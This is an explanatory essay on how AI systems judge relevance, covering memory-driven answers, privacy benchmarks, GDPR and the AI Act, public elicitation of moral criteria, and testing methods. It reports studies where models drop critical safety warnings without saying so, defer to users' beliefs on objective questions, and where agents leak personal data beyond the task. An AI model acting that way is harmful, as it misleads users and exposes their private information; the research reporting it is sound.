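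Giving one note too much weight can also make an assistant ignore another. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday questions, written by Claude Opus 5.5, in which a stored fact creates a risk. For example, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and needs a warning about carbon monoxide. After Cahyono added the note "Prefers short, simple answers", the share of answers that left out a critical point rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna, the least affected model. Between 78% and 96% of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

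Short answers can be complete. In one case, Gemini kept the warning about distance in a 23-word answer. It helped to have the models first list what the user must know and then look at her preferences. For four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than an instruction never to leave out anything important.

### When memory makes answers worse

Researchers call it *over-personalisation* when an assistant uses personal details that a request doesn't call for, or lets them bias its answer. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 requests that came with tempting but irrelevant notes about the user. The median model misused a note in at least one of three attempts on 53% of these requests. In another 200 requests, the notes recorded the user's beliefs or self-image, and the question called for an objective answer. The median model deferred to the user on about 98%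 of those.

An automatic search selected the scenarios because they caused models to make errors, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5.2 misused irrelevant notes on only 4% of requests, but failed on 23% of the requests that needed a note. Gemini 3 Pro misused irrelevant notes on 60% of requests, but failed on only 4% of those that needed one. Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well on both, at 18% and 2%, so a model can avoid one error without frequently making the other.

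When Pulipaka and colleagues replaced the notes with random ones from other scenarios, failures fell by a factor of between 2 and 12. Notes with some connection to the request evidently cause most of the failures, and a similarity search favours such notes. Hu and colleagues found another likely cause in the models' attention, which was more than twice as high for retrieved notes as for the user's question, after adjusting for length.

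### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy called *contextual integrity*. It holds that settings such as clinics and workplaces have their own norms about how information should flow, and that a flow violates privacy if it breaks them. A patient who tells her doctor about an illness loses no privacy, because the clinic's norms allow it. Nissenbaum judges a flow by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the conditions under which people shared it.

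| | If the assistant puts depression in the letter | How a change would affect the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | the assistant, writing in the applicant's name | acceptable if she adds the sentence herself |
| Recipient | a recruiter who is choosing whom to interview | probably acceptable if an occupational health nurse is planning her return to work |
| Subject | the applicant | worse if it is her brother's depression, since he never spoke to the assistant |
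| Type | mental health | acceptable if the letter gives only the dates of the gap |
| Conditions | she mentioned it while asking for advice on sleep | acceptable if she asks the assistant to include it |

The list doesn't include whether the information would help with the task. Suppose mentioning the applicant's depression would raise her chance of an interview from 20% to 30%, because the recruiter would otherwise imagine something worse. By the decision test, her depression is then relevant to the letter. The assistant's including it without her agreement would still be improper.

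It seems safer to check what information the assistant may use before it compares the options, and to let the applicant decide whether to trade her privacy for a better chance. An engineer could instead penalize disclosure in the reward function, but the right penalty would depend on the job. If an interview is worth 100 points and disclosure gains 10, a penalty of 12 would prevent disclosure but a penalty of 8 would not. Even a penalty of 12 could fail if she applied for a better job, because disclosure would gain more points.

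An assistant can use a fact without disclosing it. Suppose a user mentions her depression to get advice on sleep. When she later looks for full-time work, the assistant might steer her towards part-time jobs because it remembers her depression, even though it tells recruiters nothing. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a study of personal agents, notes that data from one context can influence decisions in another. She would find this influence hard to notice because the list of jobs doesn't show why the assistant chose them.

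### How often assistants disclose too much

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) turned contextual integrity into a test. Models wrote messages to landlords, doctors, officials and others on behalf of 10 invented people, each with about 147 personal facts. One message, for example, had to explain gaps in employment to a potential employer. GPT-5 labelled which facts each message needed and which it should leave out, while playing three people with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only the unanimous labels, which left about 56 of the 147 facts in an average task unlabelled. The test therefore covers only the facts that GPT-5 labelled consistently, and people might disagree with some of those labels.

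Over five attempts at every task, GPT-5 inappropriately revealed 25% of the facts at least once, compared with 44% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 69% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o revealed 15%, but its messages contained 44% of the facts they needed, compared with 57% for GPT-5. Instructions to protect privacy made GPT-5 leave out needed facts as well as inappropriate ones.

The models often chose the right topic but made mistakes about which details to share. In messages to a university's financial aid office, GPT-5 gave 82% of the necessary financial facts but disclosed 14% of the financial facts it should have withheld. Other mistakes were harder to understand, such as when a model told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence in a message about a lease.

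Small risks add up when people use an assistant every day. If a model wrongly reveals a fact in 1% of messages, the chance of at least one such leak in 40 messages is $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or 33%. With one attempt per task, the share of facts that GPT-5 had wrongly revealed rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40.

Agents that can read someone's email and files have more to disclose. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gave web agents 246 tasks, such as commenting on a colleague's code, along with conversations containing sensitive facts the tasks didn't require. Agents running on GPT models used such facts in 25% to 46% of the tasks.

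Asking a model about privacy can give a misleading picture of what it will do. GPT-4o gave the private answer 92% of the time when the researchers asked whether it was acceptable to share a fact, but it kept such facts out in only 64% of the tasks. The two Llama models did better in action than when asked. (The paper reports a large gap for every model, but the figures in that comparison match its scores for completing tasks instead of its scores for privacy.)

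More capable agents are not necessarily more discreet. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on requests such as sending a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also contains personal items. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required information in 97% of the scenarios and disclosed something it shouldn't have in 98%. Claude Opus 4.7's figures were 81% and 14%. The scenarios came from a search for situations that provoke leaks, so Goel and Gurevych use the rates to rank agents, not to estimate how often they leak in everyday use. Simple safeguards reduced leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points and also improved task completion, so the trade-off in *CIMemories* may not be inevitable.

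*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which someone in human resources asks an agent running GPT-6 Astra to update a hiring manager on a candidate, and the agent includes a sensitive record from the background check. Across 936 tasks worded to make oversharing tempting, 12 agents leaked information in 32.5% to 94.4% of cases. They disclosed credit card details 17% of the time and personal preferences 85% of the time. The agents may have learned that some types of information are secret without learning to consider who will read the information they share.

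Training for helpfulness may be partly why assistants share too much personal information, since sharing everything is an easy way to look helpful. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that a model fine-tuned to be helpful may bring up an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### The standard in EU law

Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes for which an organisation processes them. Lawyers call this principle *data minimisation*, although "adequate" also rules out having too little data. "Necessary" is stricter than "relevant". The applicant's depression is relevant to the gap in her work history, but it isn't necessary for the letter, which can simply say that she took ten months away from work and is ready to return.

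The same article requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, to comply and to be able to show that it does. For a consumer chatbot, the controller is normally the company that runs it, so the user doesn't have to prove that the company kept too much. The GDPR applies to a company that provides the means for writing private letters, even though it doesn't apply to the person who writes them. Processing health data needs a further justification under Article 9, such as explicit consent.

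This standard is hard to apply to assistants with memory, because they store facts before anyone knows which requests the facts will serve. Decision theory favours storing everything, since free information never has negative value and a note about someone's depression might one day improve an answer. The GDPR instead requires a company to specify its purpose first and then keep only the data necessary for it.

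A company could reply that its purpose is to personalise answers, for which almost any fact might be necessary. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that companies tend to define purposes broadly, for example as "improving services", and that this weakens the rule. It proposes judging necessity by the task the user has authorised. An assistant could then use the note about depression to answer a question about sleep, but not to write the cover letter. This seems a much better reading of the principle, though someone still has to decide which data a request in ordinary language requires. The proposal also leaves open how long the company may keep the note between questions about sleep.

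Some experimental evidence supports keeping less information in an assistant's memory. Mireshghallah and colleagues held the number of necessary facts in GPT-5's memory constant and added facts that the tasks didn't need. As they added more, the model's wrongful disclosures rose steadily, while its messages contained no more of the necessary facts than before.

### Who controls the memory

Commercial assistants let users inspect and delete the information stored about them, but this gives users less control than it seems to. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) points out that a list of stored facts doesn't show which ones the assistant uses. On LongMemEval, a standard test of long-term memory, 54% of the facts needed to answer the questions never reached the model. An applicant who sees her move to Lisbon on the list may wrongly assume that her assistant will take it into account.

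Deleting a note is also a crude form of control. If a user deletes a note about depression to keep it out of her letters, the assistant can't use it for advice on sleep either. Contextual integrity would require her to permit some uses and forbid others. Even when a user writes a note herself, the model determines how broadly it applies. For example, a user who asks for short answers doesn't mean that the assistant should leave out warnings about carbon monoxide.

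With automatic memory, the model also decides what to write down. In another of Cahyono's tests, the user mentioned in an unrelated chat, such as one about a parking form, that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the resulting notes recorded this, often as a general trait. Four of the five models then left out critical points slightly more often when answering questions on other subjects. The effect was clearly due to the remark, and not just to having had an earlier chat, only for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The user can correct such a note only after finding it.

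The company decides whether memory is on by default and how readily the model uses it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested different instructions with 87 people. For their own past ChatGPT queries, the participants compared answers generated with and without their personal information.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
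|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use memories where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

The researchers picked queries for which memory made a large difference to the answer, so the figures don't cover the many requests where it changes little. They do suggest that a company can easily make an assistant use memory too often by default. On the pairs where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, while a language model acting as judge chose it 67% of the time. Training an assistant on the model's judgments would teach it to bring up personal facts more often than its users like.

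*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also trained a model to predict people's choices, with 73% accuracy, and warns against treating a predicted preference as consent. The applicant might well prefer the more persuasive letter if she saw both, but still object to the assistant using her depression to write it.

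## Deciding whose view of relevance prevails

A woman applying for a receptionist's job can decide for herself whether to mention her depression in her application letter, because the letter is hers. But a hospital with one kidney and two patients who need it can't let each patient decide which facts are relevant, because the same list has to apply to both. If only one of them has children, they may disagree about whether dependents should count. Designers, companies, users, affected people and the public may also disagree about what belongs on the list, and the law may set different requirements.

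### Two decisions in one kidney survey

Some kidney patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but isn't compatible with them. A kidney exchange arranges swaps between such pairs, so that each donor's kidney goes to another pair's patient. An algorithm chooses the swaps using a weight for each possible transplant, and committees have often set these weights ad hoc. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried to derive the weights from the public's judgments instead in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020).

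The researchers first asked 100 people online to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. They then sorted the answers into categories.

| Attribute | Named as one that should count | Named as one that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health that depends on behaviour, such as drinking | 53 | 5 |
| General health | 44 | 9 |
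| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |

Freedman and colleagues kept the top three attributes. Another 289 people then compared imaginary patients who differed only in those attributes. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Each person judged all 28 possible pairs of the eight resulting patient types. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into scores, which ranged from 1 for the young, healthy, light drinker to 0.003 for the old, heavy drinker with cancer.

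The researchers used the first survey to choose which attributes count and the second to decide how much each one counts. They influenced the choice of attributes more than the table suggests. Their question gave age as an example, which probably helped it reach the top. Respondents also had to think of attributes themselves, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that more respondents might have accepted criminal record if asked about it directly. The researchers kept only the top three attributes because support dropped sharply after that, so someone in the second survey who cared most about dependents had no way to show it.

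The algorithm uses the scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, treating all patients alike, and then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that achieve this number. Suppose that two patients with blood type B each have a donor with type A, and one patient with type A has a donor with type B. Only one of the type B patients can join the swap. The old algorithm left that choice to details of the software, while the new one picks the patient with the higher score. Freedman and colleagues did not use the scores to choose between saving two patients and saving three, because nobody in the survey had considered such a choice.

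In simulations of five years of matching, both algorithms matched about 62% of patients. The old one treated all eight kinds of patient alike, but the new one matched the top kind nearly twice as often as the bottom kind. Most of the difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

The researchers then replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. This made very little difference to who got a kidney. In this system, the choice of attributes and the resulting order mattered much more than how strongly people preferred one patient to another. If the researchers had kept four attributes, some ties would probably have gone to parents.

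### Criteria that change while people judge

The two surveys assume that people can settle the criteria before applying them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the US who did both in one sitting. Four changed their minds about whether an attribute was relevant. One had ruled out the hours a patient could work after a transplant, but got stuck on them when comparing two patients, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". The participant had come to see work as a sign of quality of life.

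If a designer had deleted working hours after the first question, this participant would not have found a reason to care about them. If the designer had kept them, the participant's decision to exclude them would have had no effect. A fairer procedure would let people return to the list after judging some cases.

People also gave different reasons for using the same attribute. Some thought time on the waiting list mattered because those who have waited longest should go first, in which case every extra year counts. Others took it as a sign of urgency. They had heard that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average, so some of them counted waiting time only once it reached that range. Several people cared whether a patient had dependents, but not how many. Half of the participants used thresholds or similar rules, which a simple weighted sum can't represent.

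*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed 404 participants for up to two weeks. It gave them 60 kidney comparisons in each of three to five sessions, and repeated six of them twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when several attributes favored different answers. This supports the findings of a smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which also repeated kidney comparisons across sessions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which tests language models on such dilemmas, also describes human disagreement and hesitation as pervasive.

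About half of the 404 people belonged to groups that tended to rely on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case an AI system should learn from their early answers, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case it should learn from the later ones. Another 153 kept using many attributes and changing how much weight they gave each one. Models trained on their own answers made more errors, by 16 percentage points in one comparison with the most stable group.

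Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't explain why people changed, and that researchers need to ask for reasons. Until researchers do, whoever picks the session to train on partly decides which attributes count.

### Whether a majority can make a trait relevant

The Moral Machine was a website that asked the public whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid killing someone. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *Nature* in 2018. The potential victims differed in traits such as age, sex, fitness and social status. Respondents strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared criminals less often than dogs. Other researchers have since trained models on these answers to predict individual and group judgments.

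A year before those results appeared, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister had ruled out using most of these traits. Under its ninth rule, a car in an unavoidable accident must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. The commission thought that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It also said that those who create the risks of driving must not sacrifice people who have no part in them, which protects the pedestrians whom a manufacturer might forget. In 2021, Germany put the ban on weighing personal features into its road traffic law.

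The survey's majority is weaker evidence against the commission than it looks, because choosing between an old pedestrian and a young one gives people no way to say that age shouldn't count. Suppose that 60% of people think age is irrelevant and choose at random, while the other 40% always spare the young. The young survive in $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 = 70\%$ of choices. The Bradley-Terry formula would give youth a weight of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, even though most people wanted a weight of zero. Comparisons can measure how much a trait influences people's choices, but researchers have to ask separately whether it should.

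Suppose, however, that most people did want age to count, and that the public sets the goal for its roads. A pedestrian's age would then be relevant by the decision test. It wouldn't follow that age is a *morally relevant feature*, one that counts morally for or against an action. If most people preferred to spare members of their own ethnic group, that wouldn't make ethnicity a good reason to let someone else die.

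A majority has a better claim to decide when several answers are reasonable, such as how to balance a long wait against the years a patient would gain. Someone still has to decide which questions those are. In Germany, a minister chose the commission, and an elected parliament made its rule binding. The public therefore had some say through representatives who had to defend the rule openly, rather than through a count of clicks on a website.

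Whether a trait such as age is relevant can depend on the reason for using it. According to Freedman and colleagues, kidney policy in the US already takes age into account to some extent. Many of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed used age to estimate how many years a patient would gain. If doctors can estimate those years directly, age adds little for this purpose. But it still matters to someone who thinks that a 70-year-old has already had a fair share of life. A policy could use age as medical evidence but not as a measure of what someone deserves, though some interviewees worried that either use would discriminate against older patients.

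### Who proposes the criteria and who can strike them out

Other projects have given people more control over the list. In WeBuildAI (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that takes surplus food to organisations that can use it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff helped identify factors such as travel time and local poverty. Participants then built models of their own views, by comparing possible recipients or writing a scoring rule, and chose the version that represented them better. For each donation, every model ranked the recipients, and the system combined the rankings as votes.

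The participants also helped decide how much each group's votes should count, and gave the staff the most weight and the donors the least. Someone who thought travel time irrelevant could leave it out of their own model without removing it from anyone else's. Using separate models avoids some of the problems with a single list, but it works only when a system can consult many models before each decision.

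Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot and propose their own. The researchers removed some proposals, such as duplicates, and kept rules that had support across the main groups of voters. People disagreed about whether a chatbot should put the common good above individual liberty or the reverse, so neither rule made the list. Anthropic trained one experimental model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's own rules. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

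Requiring support across groups gives a large minority a veto, which protects it from the majority but leaves the most disputed questions unanswered. Anthropic also decided what to do with the project's result. It later added a principle from the project, about respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman (2024) examined people's reasons more closely in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* They define a value as what a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, so their method, *moral graph elicitation*, is the most direct attempt described here to ask people what is relevant. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about difficult requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to when responding, and summarised each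 person's answer on a card. Other participants then judged whether someone who moved from one card's value to another's would have become wiser. These judgments link the cards into a graph, in which the values most often judged wiser rank highest.

About 89% of the participants thought the outcome was fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is encouraging because people had disagreed sharply about what the chatbot should say. But a language model wrote the cards, so it influenced which considerations other people saw and how attractive those considerations sounded.

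The procedures differ most in what happens when someone objects.

| Procedure | Who proposes criteria | Who can strike one out | Recourse afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman and colleagues' surveys | 100 members of the public | the researchers, guided by the answers | none; a simulation only |
| Moral Machine | the researchers | the researchers | none |
| German commission | the commission | the commission, then parliament | courts and new laws |
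| WeBuildAI | people involved with the charity | each person, in their own model | staff make the final choice |
| Collective Constitutional AI | participants and researchers | researchers, or a large group of voters | none for participants |
| Moral graph elicitation | participants, with a chatbot's help | nobody outright, but others can rank it lower | none for participants |

Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *How to gain control and influence algorithms*, would put recourse at the centre of design. They point out that a design process finds only what the people involved consider relevant at the time, so designers must ask whether they have included the right people. Recommendation systems, for example, mostly target adults, but children use them too, and their parents may care about education as well as what the children want to watch.

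One proposal is that everyone affected by a system should be able to contest it at any stage, and that designers should trace each objection to one of three faults. The system may have the wrong data for its situation, have the wrong goal, or draw the wrong patterns from the data. A navigation system that sends drivers through California wildfires has data that no longer fits the situation. A hiring system that disadvantages women might have any of the three faults.

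People who contest a decision can bring up facts that no initial survey would find. But the designers still decide what to change, and the process helps only people who know they have something to contest. A patient who is passed over for a donor kidney because of a tie-break based on past drinking may never learn that a tie-break was used.

### The rules that companies publish

The companies behind the best-known chatbots write their models' rules themselves. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the sources of instructions. Some of the company's own rules come first, and nobody else can override them. Developers who build products on the model come next, followed by users, who can change many of the remaining defaults.

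The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has a similar order, with Anthropic first, then businesses that use the model, then users. It also says that Claude, when negotiating for a user, should be honest and considerate towards the other party but shouldn't represent that party's interests. The other party's welfare is therefore relevant to what Claude does, although that person has no say in its instructions.

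Anyone can read these documents and object to them, and companies sometimes respond. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and had changed parts of the Model Spec that conflicted with their views. But the company chose the questions and decided which objections to accept. The people it consulted had no vote, unlike the charity's participants in WeBuildAI.

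### Standards for each role

Surveys and votes mostly start from what people prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against starting there, because people construct preferences from reasons and values, often while making a decision, as the kidney interviews also suggest. Giving each outcome a single score leaves out those reasons and assumes people can trade all their values against one another. Preferences also change, and some are unacceptable, so alignment can't consist only of satisfying them.

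They propose that an AI system should instead meet "normative standards appropriate to their social roles", which everyone with a relevant stake negotiates and agrees on. A general assistant would have to live up to the ideal of a good assistant. A self-driving car would have the role of a driver on a public road. Its standards would protect people on the crossing, and a passenger in a hurry couldn't waive those standards. An algorithm that allocates kidneys might have to ignore a patient's criminal record even if most people would like it to count, much as a judge ignores inadmissible evidence.

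Seeking agreement can lead to a different decision than adding up preferences. Suppose that counting criminal records would raise the satisfaction of 90 people by 1 point each and lower that of 10 people with convictions by 8 points each. Adding these up gives $90 - 80 = 10$ points in favour. But the 10 people would have good reason to refuse, so the others would have to offer them something in return or leave criminal records out.

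In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) similarly want assistants to respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, under principles they regard as "the outcome of fair deliberation". Both proposals explain why a user's wishes sometimes shouldn't prevail, but neither makes it obvious who belongs in the negotiation. Someone must judge whose interests are relevant before inviting all the relevant stakeholders.

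*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes that judgment part of the definition of the problem. LaCroix asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", rather than just whether it is aligned. Misalignment can arise because the system has the wrong objective, because people lack information about what it does, or because they want different things. Fixing one of these doesn't fix the others. Even if a system has exactly the objective its owner intended and people can see what it does, it can still serve one group at another's expense.

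This covers a buyer and seller who understand each other perfectly but want different prices, a case that LaCroix's earlier argument about language left open. The sources of misalignment can also make one another worse. For example, predictive policing systems learn from arrest records, which are a biased stand-in for crime. The communities most affected also have the least ability to correct the results.

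LaCroix's question has a fairly precise answer for the simulated kidney exchange. The new algorithm is aligned with the people who took the surveys, and it disadvantages patients at the bottom of their ranking, who get a match about half as often as those at the top. The answer doesn't determine whether that disadvantage is acceptable. LaCroix argues that institutions have to manage such conflicts continually, by deciding who sets objectives, who evaluates systems and how affected communities can challenge them.

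### Disagreement, representation and expertise

These institutions may never reach agreement. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, point out that consensus isn't guaranteed even within one community. A sarcastic meme may be funny to one person and offensive to another, but a moderator still has to leave it up or take it down. Requiring unanimity would make agreement even harder to reach. If one person in ten objects to an attribute, a random panel of 20 has only a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) of including nobody who objects.

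People may find it easier to agree on what should not count. Almost all of the 20 people in the kidney interviews ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation without prompting, though they disagreed about dependents, obesity and criminal records. A short list of exclusions could therefore be a realistic first agreement. The software would still have to choose between two patients who tie, and without an agreed criterion its choice may depend on how someone wrote the program. A deliberate lottery would be better, because everyone could at least see that it gave both patients the same chance.

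A sound procedure can still consult the wrong people. Freedman and colleagues recruited participants on a website for paid online tasks, and say this sample may not represent the population. They call the work a proof of concept, and want patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff involved before anyone uses such weights. People also drop out of repeated surveys. Of the 1,410 people who took part in *Moral Change or Noise?*, only 404 gave valid answers in three or more sessions.

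A sample that perfectly represents the public might still be unfair to patients. Few members of the public need a kidney, and fewer still have a blood type that makes them hard to match, so the people with the most at stake would have very few of the votes. WeBuildAI dealt with this by giving groups separate shares of the vote, but people then have to negotiate those shares. No sample is neutral, because somebody has to choose which group it should represent.

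One reason to leave the list to experts is that they know some things the public doesn't. Freedman and colleagues note that people who judge whether skin cancer in remission should count ought to hear from a doctor about the prognosis. A survey that skips this step collects guesses about medicine along with moral views. But the same researchers doubt that medical training helps much in deciding whether a patient's small children should count. Earlier research that Keswani and colleagues discuss suggests that kidney specialists prefer to leave the social questions to policymakers.

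It makes sense, then, for experts to say which facts predict an outcome, and for a wider group to decide which outcomes matter. These two tasks are not always easy to separate. Some interviewees saw obesity as a medical risk, others saw it as a sign of irresponsibility, and others worried that it reflects poverty or genes. A doctor can correct the first group's estimate of the risk, but a policy that counts obesity against people because of that risk will also penalise those whose obesity results from poverty or genes.

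### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 10* of the European Union's AI Act requires the data sets used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and complete as possible, in view of the system's intended purpose. High-risk uses include sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams and assessing credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Most ordinary chatbot conversations fall outside this category.

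The duty under Article 10 falls on the provider, normally the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must ensure that input data, the information fed into the system during use, is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls that data. If an employer buys a CV sorter, the developer is responsible for the old CVs used to train it, and the employer is responsible for the new ones it feeds in.

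Neither duty applies yet, because an amending law of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, confirms that the delay covers the parts of the Act that contain both articles. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Data protection law applies in the meantime.

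Companies also have little official guidance on what counts as "relevant" data. The law presumes that a high-risk system complies if it follows the official European technical standards. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

When the rules do apply, they will catch some failures. A CV sorter trained only on engineers' careers, for example, would be hard to defend as a tool for hiring nurses. But relevance under the Act depends on the system's intended purpose, which is defined as the use the provider intends, so the provider sets the goal against which others will check its data. If the stated purpose is to predict who will stay in a job for two years, ten months off work may well be relevant. An applicant who thinks her illness should not count against her would have to challenge the purpose or rely on discrimination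 law.

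## Testing whether a system picks out the relevant facts

To challenge a CV sorter's decision, an applicant first needs evidence that her illness affected it. Someone with access to the sorter could submit her CV twice, changing only the reason for a ten-month gap from illness to travel. If the sorter rejects only the version that mentions illness, the illness made the difference. This test doesn't require understanding how the sorter works internally.

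### Two tests that need each other

Submitting the two CVs is an *invariance test*, in which the tester changes a fact that ought not to matter and checks whether the judgement stays the same. In a *sensitivity test*, the tester changes a fact that ought to matter and checks whether the judgement moves in the right direction. If a hospital is hiring nurses, for example, the tester could delete the nursing licence from the CV.

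Four imaginary sorters would change their recommendations this often:

| How the sorter decides | When only the reason for the gap changes | When only the licence disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends everyone | 0% | 0% |
| Rejects anyone who has been ill | 100% | 0% |
| Recommends at random | 50% | 50% |
| Recommends anyone with a licence | 0% | 100% |

The sorter that recommends everyone gets a perfect score on the invariance test because it never changes its answer. The tester learns only from the sensitivity test that it would also send someone without a licence to an interview. The tester also has to write down the expected answer beforehand, because a sorter that recommended only unlicensed applicants would score 100% in the last column even though its answers changed in the wrong direction.

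Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the tester should also submit the same CV several times. If the recommendation changes 8% of the time when the CV stays the same, and 10% of the time when the reason for the gap changes, then changing the reason accounts for only about 2 of those 10 percentage points.

A system can also pass an invariance test while relying on a stand-in for the fact it should ignore. If a sorter ignores an applicant's sex but marks down every career break, changing "Mr" to "Ms" will have no effect, yet women who took time off to have children will do worse. The tester has to vary the career break as well.

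Several of the tests described earlier use both ideas. They include the car wash questions, CollabLLM's ambiguous and clear requests, and MemCalib's separate counts of stored facts that have too much influence and those that have too little. Tests of moral judgement have mostly focused on invariance.

### Right answers and right reasons

*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations.

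A model that advises a hospital to ignore a kidney patient's criminal record may have based its advice on whether the record bears on the patient's need. It may also have repeated an answer to a similar question in its training data. A tester can't tell which from one answer, but the two processes could lead to different advice about the next patient. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), where one of the co-authors works, lists allocating organ transplants as a decision that nobody should hand to a model before determining whether the model is competent.

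Haas and colleagues identify three difficulties. A model may only imitate moral reasoning. Moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral in themselves, and the relevant ones vary with context. People around the world also disagree about morality, so a model used worldwide needs a different standard from one that serves a single community. Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial tests, designed to make a model fail, with confirmatory tests, designed to find positive evidence of competence.

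### Tidy cases and cluttered ones

Most moral test cases help the model pick out the relevant facts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Discerning What Matters* how writers "pre-highlight" the facts that matter. The writers leave out details such as the weather and the furniture, use verbs such as "steal" and "lie", and end with a choice between two actions. Readers also assume that a storyteller mentions things for a reason.

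The sentence "Maria stole medicine for her sick son" contains almost all the morally relevant facts. Someone standing in the pharmacy would see a queue, a broken light and a woman putting a box in her bag while talking on the phone about a fever. They would have to work out that the box and the fever mattered.

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to measure how much difference this makes. In the first, six language models and 22 members of the public answered questions about 12 cases from published research. They had to name the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs and said which did each of these things better.

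The second experiment used 12 new cases based on unpublished stories. The researchers removed morally loaded language from the cases and filled them with irrelevant detail. They also added answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people judged the answers.

The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to the results. Its estimates imply the following chances that a judge would prefer an answer to a lay person's on naming the relevant features:

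| | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Philosophers | not included | no significant difference |

Four of the six models beat the lay respondents on the published cases, but none did on the new cases, and three did significantly worse. On the new cases, the models still explained their reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did. They were worse at picking out the relevant features, and Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighting them.

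The lay respondents were a harder standard to beat than they sound, because Kilov and colleagues used only the best of several lay answers to each case. The philosophers may have failed to beat them because training in ethics doesn't help people notice what matters, or because the judges couldn't recognise when it had helped. On average, 73% of the judges who saw the same pair of answers to a new case agreed with the majority. With about nine judges per pair, guessing would produce about 64%.

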